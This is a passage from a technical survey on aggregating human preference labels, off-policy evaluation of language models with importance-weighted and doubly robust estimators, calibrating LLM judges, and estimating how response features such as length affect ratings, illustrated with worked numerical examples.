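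Average reward also gives most weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn "could be quite dangerous". In the Pell Grant example, these people are students with a serious need, but they could equally be a few fanatics. The Bradley–Terry model can't separate strength of feeling from consistency. It infers a large difference in reward whenever a rater nearly always makes the same choice, so a careful rater with mild preferences may count for more than a careless one with strong preferences. Under Borda count, raters who understand the rule can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

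Another approach is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues object that each group's rewards have an arbitrary zero point, and moving it can change which group appears worst off. They prove that weighted averages are essentially the only way of combining a response's rewards that avoids this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid it by using regret, the difference between the reward a group would get from a policy trained for it alone and the reward it gets from the shared policy. The zero point cancels in the subtraction, so a developer can choose the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group.

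The loss from pooling also has limits. Halpern and colleagues describe bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, where $\eta$ measures how reliably raters choose the better response. For large $\eta$, the best average reward can, in the worst case, exceed the Borda winner's by a factor between about $\eta$ and a constant multiple of $\eta^2$. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a factor below about $\eta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit by training a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy. Pooled labels therefore support better rules than Borda count, but the worst-case loss under any such rule grows with $\eta$.

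### Predicting an individual rater's labels

Personalisation avoids some of these compromises if developers can predict what a particular person would choose. How accurate those predictions can be depends on how consistent people are. In the earlier example with a 50–50 split and a persistent disagreement of 0.6, a pooled model would be right at most 50% of the time. Because no model can predict the raters' inconsistency, the accuracy of a perfect model of each individual would range from 80%, if the inconsistency is concentrated in some raters, to 89%, if it is spread evenly.

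On other comparisons a pooled model can do quite well, because many people want the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. Without any information about the user, reward models chose correctly 70–75% of the time, because clear and constructive answers suit most people. A score of 75% on such a test is therefore not evidence of personalisation. A model with access to the user's true criteria was right about 98% of the time.

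A better check is to predict one person's choices with a model fitted to somebody else. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) does this by scoring each user's held-out comparisons with a reward fitted to that user, one fitted to a randomly chosen other user, and one fitted to everybody. The method has learned about the individual only to the extent that the user's own reward predicts their choices better than the other user's reward does.

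*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) includes a similar control. Its method gives a language model examples of one rater's judgements and has it predict that rater's other labels, which can take more than two values. With eight examples, accuracy was 50.1% for harmlessness and 52.5% for helpfulness. When the examples came from other raters, accuracy was 46.0% and 48.3%, so using the rater's own examples added about four percentage points. With a single example, there was no gain for harmlessness.

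On items where at least two of three raters agreed, the method averaged 49.0% for harmlessness across all its settings, slightly below the 50.2% achieved by always guessing a rater's most common label. For helpfulness, it averaged 52.7%, against 46.4% for the same guess. The majority verdict of the three raters matched an individual's label 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. These last two figures are inflated because the majority includes the rater's own vote, but they suggest that other people's opinions of the same response can be more informative than a few examples of a rater's opinions of other items.

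Predicting whether people will approve of a personalised response is also difficult. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained for this purpose reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). Strong general-purpose language models did about as well. The human judges agreed with one another only moderately, and they were rating how well a response suited another user, who might have rated it differently.

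Most of these methods need some labels or other information from the person whose choices they predict. For someone new, a developer has to use a pooled model or predict from the person's group membership. InstructGPT's pooled reward models predicted about 70% of new raters' choices, and a personal model would have to do better than that using the few labels a new user is willing to give.

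## Predicting how raters would score a different model

Off-policy evaluation estimates one model's value from ratings of another model's responses. A model's value is the average label that raters would give its responses. The model that wrote the rated responses is the logging policy, and the model whose value the developer wants to estimate is the target policy.

Suppose an assistant answers every question either briefly or at length, and raters approve or disapprove of each answer. They approve of 50% of short answers and 70% of long ones. The logging policy answers briefly 80% of the time and the target policy only 20% of the time, so the target's true value is

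$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 66\%,$$

compared with 54% for the logging policy. The developer knows none of these approval rates, but has a log of 1,000 rated answers. Raters approved 400 of the 800 short answers and 140 of the 200 long ones. We assume that the log meets the conditions for identification described earlier.

### Three estimators

The direct method trains a reward model on the log, has the target policy write new answers, and averages the predicted labels. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts 50% approval for short answers but predicts 60% for long ones, when the true rate is 70%. If 20% of the target policy's answers are short and 80% are long, the estimate is $0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 58\%$, which is 8 points below the true value of 66%.

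The same reward model looks nearly right on the logged answers, where its average prediction is just 2 points too low because only a fifth of the answers are long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference in accuracy between the training responses and the new policy's responses the "reward-model generalization gap".

Importance weighting needs no reward model. It gives each logged label a weight equal to the target policy's probability of the response divided by the logging policy's:

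$$w(x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

A short answer gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and a long one gets $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The 400 approvals of short answers count as 100, and the 140 approvals of long answers count as 560, for a total of 660 out of 1,000, or 66%.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the weighted labels to correct it:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat m(x_j, \tilde y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i, y_i)\,\big[L_i - \hat m(x_i, y_i)\big].$$

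Here $\hat m$ is the reward model's prediction, the $\tilde y_j$ are new responses from the target policy, and the $L_i$ are the logged labels. The residual, in square brackets, is the label minus the prediction. It averages 0 for short answers and 10 points for long ones. Long answers make up a fifth of the log and have a weight of 4, so the correction is $0.2 \times 4 \times 10 = 8$ points, which raises the estimate from 58% to 66%.

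The estimator is "doubly robust" because it needs only the weights or the reward model to be right. Suppose the developer wrongly thinks that the logging policy gave short and long answers equally often. The weights become 0.4 and 1.6, with these results:

| Estimator | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 66% | 38% |
| Doubly robust, reward model predicts 60% for long answers | 66% | 61% |
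| Doubly robust, reward model predicts 70% for long answers | 66% | 66% |

When the weights and the reward model are both wrong, their errors multiply. The wrong weight for long answers is 60% too small, and the reward model scores those answers 10 points too low. Long answers make up 80% of the target model's answers, so the final error is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 4.8$ points.

The doubly robust estimator is also more precise than plain importance weighting. With 1,000 labels and correct weights, its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) is 2.7 points even with the faulty reward model, compared with 4.3 points for plain importance weighting.

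If the developer randomly assigned texts to raters, the logging probabilities are known exactly, which Lin and colleagues use in their work on texts with numerical ratings. The weights are then correct, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the reward model predicts. The developer can therefore train that model on other ratings, including confounded ones.

### A log without long answers

Now suppose the logging policy always answered briefly. The log contains 1,000 short answers, of which raters approved 500. The reward model predicts 50% for short answers, so the residuals average zero and the correction is zero. The doubly robust estimate goes back to 58%, which depends entirely on the reward model's unchecked prediction for long answers.

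Importance weighting does worse. It gives every short answer a weight of 0.2, so its estimate is 10%, which would be correct only if raters rejected every long answer. Given the log, the true value could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on what raters think of long answers.

A log with very few long answers is almost as bad. If the logging policy writes them 1% of the time, each has a weight of 80. A sample of 100 ratings has a 37% chance of containing no long answers, which leaves the doubly robust estimate near 58%. With exactly one long answer, the estimate is about 90% if the rater approved of it and about 10% if not. These estimates are right on average over many samples, but a developer has only one sample.

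### Using pairwise comparisons

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to labels that compare two responses. Both responses come from the logging policy, and the aim is to estimate how often raters would prefer the target policy's response to the logging policy's. Let $\hat g(x, y, y')$ be a preference model's prediction of the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. For each logged comparison, the estimator computes

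$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(x, \tilde y, y) + \hat g(x, \tilde y, y')\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\big[w(x,y) - w(x,y')\big]\,\big[L - \hat g(x, y, y')\big]$$

and then averages the results. The first part predicts how a new response from the target policy would do against each of the two logged ones. The second part corrects the prediction using the actual label.

Each label counts twice, because a win for one response is a loss for the other. Suppose a long answer with weight 4 beats a short answer with weight 0.25, and the preference model had predicted this with probability 0.6. The residual is 0.4, so the comparison adds $\tfrac12 \times 3.75 \times 0.4 = 0.75$ before averaging. A comparison of two short answers adds nothing, whatever the residual, because their weights are equal and cancel.

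Xu and colleagues prove that the estimator's error shrinks to zero with more data if either the preference model or the logging policy's probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If both errors shrink fast enough, the estimator eventually becomes as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be. These results require the weights to stay below a fixed limit, which is a form of the coverage condition.

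They tested the guarantee on film reviews written by a small language model, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The target policy had been trained with DPO to write more positive reviews, and its true win rate against the logging policy was 68.1%. To make the preference model wrong, they replaced its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1, so the direct method alone would have given about 50%. To make the logging probabilities wrong, they used probabilities from the language model before fine-tuning.

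Averaged over 500 simulations, the error was much larger when both parts were wrong, and it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. When either part was right, a moderately large sample reduced the error substantially, and when both were right, it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The experiment confirms the theorem under favourable conditions, because the researchers could compute the true probabilities and had trained the target policy on the logging policy's responses.

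The researchers also trained policies to maximise the estimate, after capping the largest weights. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policies beat PPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO.

### Why weights collapse for long responses

A real response is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Small differences between models therefore compound. If the target policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the logging policy does, the response's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each probability is lower by the same factor, the weight is about 1/17,000.

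Most logged responses have weights near zero. The logarithm of the weight, averaged over logged responses, is minus the KL divergence of the logging policy from the target, and this divergence tends to grow with response length. The expected weight is still 1, but only because a few very rare responses have enormous weights, and a log of a few thousand responses will usually contain none of them. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the doubly robust correction then almost vanishes, as it did in the log without long answers.

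A common way to measure this problem is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative. In the 80/20 example, the 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 308. If only 1% of logged answers were long, it would be 16.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai show that adding the plain average residual from the log, without the weights, gives an unbiased estimate only if the prediction error is the same on average for both policies' responses. This unweighted version is the usual form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many machine predictions. In the example, the average residual is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points, so the estimate rises only from 58% to 60%.

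Their alternative, OTROPE, weights labelled responses by how similar they are in meaning to the target policy's responses. It represents each response as an embedding and chooses the weights that bring the labelled responses, as a group, as close as possible to the target policy's. In the basic version, each labelled response's weight is the share of the target policy's responses for which it is the nearest match. The method does not need probabilities from either model, so it also works for models available only through an online service. In the researchers' simulations, it had the lowest error of the methods tested as the two policies diverged.

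The method assumes that similar responses have similar prediction errors. An answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and one naming Cyril Ramaphosa may have very similar embeddings, but raters who know the facts would judge them differently. The method also can't make up for missing evidence. If every logged answer is short, the nearest match to a long answer is still a short one, and the estimate stays at 58%.

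### A benchmark with five policies

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They compared it with a copy that used a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-5 rather than people scored every response, and they treated its scores as correct.

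The direct method used a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, whose scores the researchers had calibrated on a sample of GPT-5's scores. It put 94% of pairs of policies in the right order. Self-normalised importance weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of labels, got 38% right, worse than guessing. The researchers had expected a doubly robust estimator to do best, but the best one also scored 94%, because its weighted correction added almost no information.

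They first suspected that a few extreme weights were dominating the estimates, so they smoothed the weights by making them rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size enormously:

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
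| Same model, new system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The smoothed estimator still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. A high effective sample size means that the estimate doesn't depend on just a few labels, but the labels may still not represent the responses the target writes. If every weight in the 80/20 example were 1, the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, but the estimate would be the logging policy's 54%. In the log without long answers, the correct weights are also all equal, so the effective sample size is again 1,000, even though 80% of what the target writes is missing from the log.

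Something similar may have happened in the benchmark. With the unhelpful model excluded, the smoothed estimator's typical error was only about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to that of the direct method. If the policies were of similar quality, an estimator that gave each one roughly the logging policy's score would also have small errors, but it would rank the policies in close to random order.

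Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of any such weighted estimate. Take a set of responses that make up a share $\alpha$ of the target policy's output and a share $\beta$ of the logging policy's. With $n$ logged labels,

$$\text{standard error} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the least random variation in labels within the set, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses inside it. For long answers in the example, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.46$ and $\chi^2 = 0$. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is at least 2.6 points. If only 1% of logged answers were long, it would be at least 12 points, and smoothing the weights could not reduce it without introducing bias.

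To estimate $\beta$ for real text, the researchers count a response as typical of the target policy if its average surprisal per token under that policy is at or below the 90th percentile for the policy's own responses. The last column of the table gives the share of logged responses that qualify. The researchers recommend against relying on logged data when this share is below 70%. Only the copy with a new seed reaches 70%.

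They calculate that the bound multiplies the standard error by 24 to 61 for the other three policies. Low coverage alone seems to explain little of this increase. For the larger model, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2, so most of its factor of 24 apparently comes from the mismatch inside the set.

The probabilities were also unreliable. The copy with a new seed has the same probabilities as the logging policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, but the raw figure was 26%. The researchers suspect differences in how text was split into tokens, rounding errors and randomness in the online service. They can't say how much of the failure comes from these errors and how much from poor coverage. At the time of the study, weighting would have been impossible for chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies didn't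 let users obtain the probability of a given response.

### Calibrating and auditing a judge

A judge's score has no fixed relation to what raters think, so developers have to calibrate it. Landesberg and Narayan take a sample of responses that have both a judge's score and a label, and fit a curve that predicts the average label for each score. If responses that the judge scores at 80 get an average label of 65, the predicted label for a new response with a score of 80 is 65. They require that the curve never fall as the judge's score rises. The version that ranked best also uses the response's length to predict the label, because judges often favour long answers.

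Calibration improved absolute scores more than rankings. It raised the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly from 91% to 94% and cut its typical error from 0.083 to 0.026. The raw judge's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while intervals that accounted for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95% of the time.

A curve fitted to the logging policy's responses may be wrong for another policy. For any target policy, the error in the average calibrated score equals the average residual (label minus calibrated score) on that policy's responses. A developer can therefore check the curve by collecting labels for 50 to 200 of the target policy's responses and testing whether the average residual is zero.

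In the benchmark, the copy, the new system prompt and the larger model passed the audit. The unhelpful model failed with an average residual of $-0.31$, meaning the calibrated judge's scores for it averaged 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. When a policy fails, the researchers recommend either recalibrating with labels for that policy or not reporting an absolute score.

A small audit can miss small errors. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.03. A shift of 0.31 would then be obvious, but a shift of 0.02 would probably go unnoticed, even though it could change which of two similar models looks better. The average can also be zero when a judge overrates some kinds of response and underrates others. Models that judge their own work need particular care, since GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points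 in a coding test.

Some judges seem to stay better calibrated than others when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model against a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct. As the policy changed during training, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the true success rate was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The questions had objectively correct answers, so the result may not apply to raters' preferences.

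*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used a random 10% of human labels to correct LLM judges' estimates of how often people preferred one model to another. Without correction, GPT-4o mini overestimated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus. The better corrections gave 90% intervals that contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. However, these intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, so they would often be too wide to show which of two closely matched models people prefer.

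### New labels compared with old ones

Off-policy evaluation developed partly for medicine and similar fields, where trying a new policy can harm people. But developers can generate thousands of test responses from a language model at little cost without showing them to users. Having people judge the responses costs more, so developers should compare the value of a new label with that of an old one.

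In the 80/20 example, labeling 1,000 new answers from the target policy would give a standard error of 1.5 points. Plain importance weighting of 1,000 old labels gives 4.3 points, about the same as 120 new labels would give. If only 1% of the logged answers were long, five new labels would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 old ones.

New labels also make the weights unnecessary. The developer can average the judge's predictions over many of the target's answers and add the average residual from the few that people have labelled. With the faulty reward model as the judge, the residual on the target's answers averages $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ points, so the estimate is again 66%. This works for any judge if the developer randomly picks which answers people label, and an accurate judge reduces the number of labels needed.

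In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, having GPT-5 score 5,000 responses from each of the five policies cost $55. Scoring them all with the cheap judge and calibrating it on about 250 of GPT-5's scores cost about $4 and put 99% of pairs in the right order. These figures exclude the cost of the audits. The saving could be larger with human labels because people cost much more than GPT-5.

A judge can't replace people entirely. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies a system that chooses which pairs of models people compare next. A judge lets the system show people a given pair less often. But if that frequency shrinks to zero, the estimate of the pair's win rate no longer improves at the usual rate as data accumulate, even with the judge.

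New labels are especially valuable if users chose their own model, because their tastes then confound the old ratings. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of readers who like concise summaries, choose a model known for them, and then rate it highly.

Jin and Syrgkanis propose a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The developer uses it to learn how people rate different outputs, then reruns every model on stored prompts and averages each model's predicted ratings. They prove that the experiment and the reruns together identify each model's value if the experiment contains the kinds of output the models produce and each output depends only on the recorded prompt. The large log isn't needed for identification, but it can make the estimates more precise. They compared six ways of using the log, and none was best in every test.

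### Choosing which cases to label

Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, work out how best to choose which records to label when developers can afford only a few new labels, the log contains many unlabelled records, and a machine predictor can guess the labels. The chance of labelling a record should be proportional to its importance weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the label around the prediction. This favours records whose labels are likely to be far from the prediction and whose actions the target policy would take more often than the logging policy did.

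Suppose the 1,000 answers in the 80/20 example had no labels and the developer could pay for 100. By this rule, a long answer should be about 15 times as likely to get a label as a short one. The developer would label about 79 long and 21 short answers, compared with about 20 long and 80 short if they were chosen at random. With accurate predictions for each length, the doubly robust estimate would have a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 8.3 under random choice. That is about as precise as labelling 100 new answers from the target policy, which would have almost the same mix of lengths.

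Chae and colleagues tested the method on votes from Arena, where users compare two models' responses and can also declare a tie or call both bad. They used the first two prompts of 21,685 sessions and counted a vote as a success unless the user called both responses bad. The policy they studied chooses whether each pair contains two closed models, two open-weight models or one of each. They asked how often users would find at least one response acceptable if each kind of pair appeared equally often.

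With all the votes, the estimate was 95.8%, compared with 96.7% under Arena's actual policy. The researchers then hid most of the votes and used the method to choose which to reveal. Its typical error was 55% to 62% lower than with random choice. With 30% of the votes revealed, the error was 0.33 points instead of 0.86. The policies differed by only about 0.9 points, so the error from random choice could easily have obscured the difference. With 30% to 50% of the votes revealed, the method needed 37% to 48% fewer labels than random choice to get equally narrow confidence intervals.

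They measured error against the estimate from all the votes, so the experiment shows that the method saves labels but does not test whether the full estimate is right. The policy also had only three options, far fewer than a language model has when it writes a response. In a separate test on case notes from a homelessness charity, choosing cases by the predictor's uncertainty alone produced little of the improvement, which suggests the importance weights are needed.

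Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome under the target policy, so developers have to rely on guesses about it. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues study how to divide a budget among sources of guesses that differ in cost, bias and noise. They use the guesses only to improve the reward model and keep them out of the weighted correction, so biased guesses can make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it.

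The researchers derive a rule for when a guess improves the estimate. In one example, the logging policy gives a response 20% of the time, the response has 10 real ratings and 70% approval, and the source's guesses have about 50% more variance than real ratings. One guess alone improves precision if the source's bias is below 32 points. With a bias of 20 points, two guesses are best and four are worse than none. With a bias of 5 points, every extra guess helps. Using the rule to plan which guesses to collect lowered the mean squared error by 21% in a synthetic medical problem and by 11% in an educational one where language models made the guesses.

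*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict how hospital patients' blood tests would have changed under a different dose of potassium or sodium. Adding these predictions to the direct method improved its estimates most when the two policies differed greatly, and the benefit levelled off as the number of predictions grew. Chatbot developers seldom need such predictions, because they can show raters the new response.

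### When logged ratings are enough

Old ratings work well when the new policy is close to the old one. A slightly retrained model, or the same model with a small change to its settings, may mostly write responses like those in the log. Landesberg and Narayan also expect weighting to remain useful for short outputs and for systems that choose among a few tools, because these have far fewer possible actions to cover.

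*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), for example, evaluates rules for choosing which tool a health-coaching assistant uses and which style it answers in, leaving the wording of the replies to the language model. The researchers capped importance weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap. Users had rated 80% of turns, so they also adjusted for how likely each turn was to be rated. The estimates cover only the next reply, and the researchers do not claim to know how a different rule would affect users over a whole course of coaching.

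## Measuring how one feature of a response changes its rating

Raters may prefer a new model's answers because they are longer, or because they contain more of what the raters wanted to know. If raters like length itself, training on their labels will teach the model to pad its answers. But if they like the extra information, penalising long answers may remove it.

Voting records rarely show how much a single feature changes a response's rating, because many features occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The associations of formatting, length and language with votes overlapped, and bold type and varied vocabulary were the most stable predictors. An earlier analysis of a similar website adjusted its ranking of models for length and formatting, but could not determine whether style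 was a bias or a sign of quality. The feature weights that WIMHF estimates from past choices have the same limitation.

### Why comparing long with short responses fails

Let $W$ be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the long and short versions of the same response, alike in every other way. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the average effect of such a feature on a reward model's score $R$ as

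$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the obvious shortcut is to subtract the average score of the short responses from that of the long ones. This gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1]}_{\text{effect of length on the long responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]}_{\text{difference that would remain if all were short}}.$$

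Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a complete answer and nothing for length, and that 80% of long answers but only 20% of short ones are complete. Long answers then score 0.6 points higher on average, although length has no effect on the score. A larger dataset would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6-point difference.

The effect can also depend on which responses we change. Adding a sentence may raise the rating of a one-word answer but not of an answer that already fills a page. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguish the average effect among responses that have the feature, the average among those that lack it, and the average over all responses. A developer considering whether to shorten long answers needs the first average.

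### Is "the same response, only longer" well defined?

A writer could lengthen the bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" by restating the question, repeating the name, adding the year he took office or advising the user to check a recent source. The first two changes add only padding, which raters may dislike for its own sake, while the other two add content. The effect of length therefore has no definite value until we specify how the response gets longer. Reber and colleagues accept this and treat the instruction given to the rewriter as part of the feature's definition.

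Changing one feature of a response can easily add content by accident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates verbosity with a sentence saying that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds references to jogging, cycling and the hormone cortisol, and a suggestion to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Someone may prefer it simply for the advice on how much to exercise.

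Some features don't apply to some responses. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The resulting question was whether the user wanted the clothes to be "annoyingly the same size".

Other features can be edited without changing the rest of the response. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) altered only the reference list, for example by shuffling the words in each title. Three kinds of alteration each made four automated judges less likely to prefer the response, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Length is harder to isolate because adding words also adds content.

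### Rewriting a response twice

A language model told to make a response longer and "change *nothing* else" will usually also correct the spelling, tidy the formatting and replace the tone with its own. The difference between the original's rating and the rewrite's therefore reflects these changes as well as the added length.

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, removes the side effects by never scoring the original. For a short response $y$, it works as follows:

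1. A language model rewrites $y$ to be longer, giving $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$.
2. The model rewrites that version to be shorter again, giving $\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1), 0)$.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the estimated effect for this response is $R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$.

If a response is long, the model first shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. The shorter rewrite's score is again subtracted from the longer rewrite's score. The estimate is the average of these differences over all responses.

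In one sample, a short, uncapitalised forum post about the history of shooting games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer rewrite scored 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.147. By this measure, length accounts for about 0.007 of the gain, and the rest came from other changes that GPT-4o made in the first rewrite and did not undo in the second.

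### Two assumptions behind the cancellation

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's other features into those that rewriting never changes ($Z$) and those that it may change ($\xi$).

The first assumption is that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction. This holds if the model corrects spelling whether it is lengthening or shortening a response, but fails if it adds new facts only when lengthening. Suppose half the longer rewrites gain a fact that raises the rating by 0.4 points, and the shorter rewrites always lose it. RATE's estimate of the effect of length will then be 0.2 points too high, because it includes the effect of the added facts.

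The second assumption is that the reward is a sum of two parts,

$$R = f(X, W, Z) + g(X, \xi),$$

so that the value of a side effect is the same in long and short responses. If the first assumption also holds, $g$ has the same average in both rewrites and disappears when we subtract. To see how this can fail, suppose the rewriter always adds bullet points, and the reward model gives them 0.5 points in a long answer but takes off 0.5 in a short one. Suppose also that length makes no difference to the score of plain text. The rewriter behaves identically in both directions, yet RATE reports an effect of 1 point.

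These conditions are sufficient, and Reber and colleagues offer the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work in principle. A developer can partly check whether the side effects cancel by strengthening the correlation between length and some other feature in the dataset. If they do cancel, the estimate should stay roughly the same.

### Tests with a known answer

In the first such test, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also correcting the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE, which compares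 the two rewrites, gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the simple comparison of the two groups of reviews and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels as the researchers added more errors, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on its output. The researchers raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and made the opposite change among negative reviews. The estimate from the simple comparison followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate began near zero and drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate again hardly changed.

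The researchers then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, and the researchers suggest that the reported "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to correct biases in an earlier model, including a bias towards length. RATE's estimates indicate that the newer model improved on the earlier one less than the simple comparison implies, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

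Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so this result depends on the two assumptions. Length is also a harder case than an initial vowel. Lengthening and shortening are more likely to have different side effects, so RATE's estimates for length may still include some reward for added content.

### Measuring the effect on people

RATE measures how a reward model responds to a feature, and raters may respond differently. The effect on raters is the difference between the share who would prefer the longer version to a competing response $B$ and the share who would prefer the shorter version to $B$. An experimenter can estimate it by randomly assigning each rater to see one of the two versions next to $B$, in random positions, without mentioning the edit. The estimate is the difference between the two groups in the share who prefer their version to $B$. Showing a rater both versions together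 measures a different effect, because padding is easier to notice beside the same answer without it.

Both versions should be rewrites, as in RATE, because rewriting can change ratings. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement. They also slightly preferred them for authenticity, which the model's instructions had not directly requested. If one group saw originals and the other saw edited texts, the measured effect would include this preference for the model's style.

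Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. Labels are the main expense, because detecting a 5-point effect with 80% probability takes about 1,600 labels for each version.

The closest experiment on length is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys compared them in pairs. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Twelve attorneys then returned to judge 300 of their pairs again, with the lengths reversed. For each pair, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that exceeded it by about the original difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000.

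The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split its original advantage into a part $\ell$ that follows length and a remainder $q$, assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of $\ell$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + q + \ell, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + q - \ell.$$

This gives $\ell = 13.3$ points and $q = 7.0$ points, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. In the original data, the better document had won 64.0% of comparisons where the lengths were closest and 65.7% where they were furthest apart, so an analyst looking only at the size of the difference in length might have concluded that length hardly mattered.

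The experiment has two weaknesses as a measure of the effect of length alone. The longer documents may have contained more useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so $\ell$ is not necessarily a bias. Every returning attorney also judged a reversed pair, so there is no comparison group to show how much their verdicts would have changed if they had seen the original pair again. With only 12 attorneys, the 95% interval for the fall in the win rate is wide, from 11 to 41 points.

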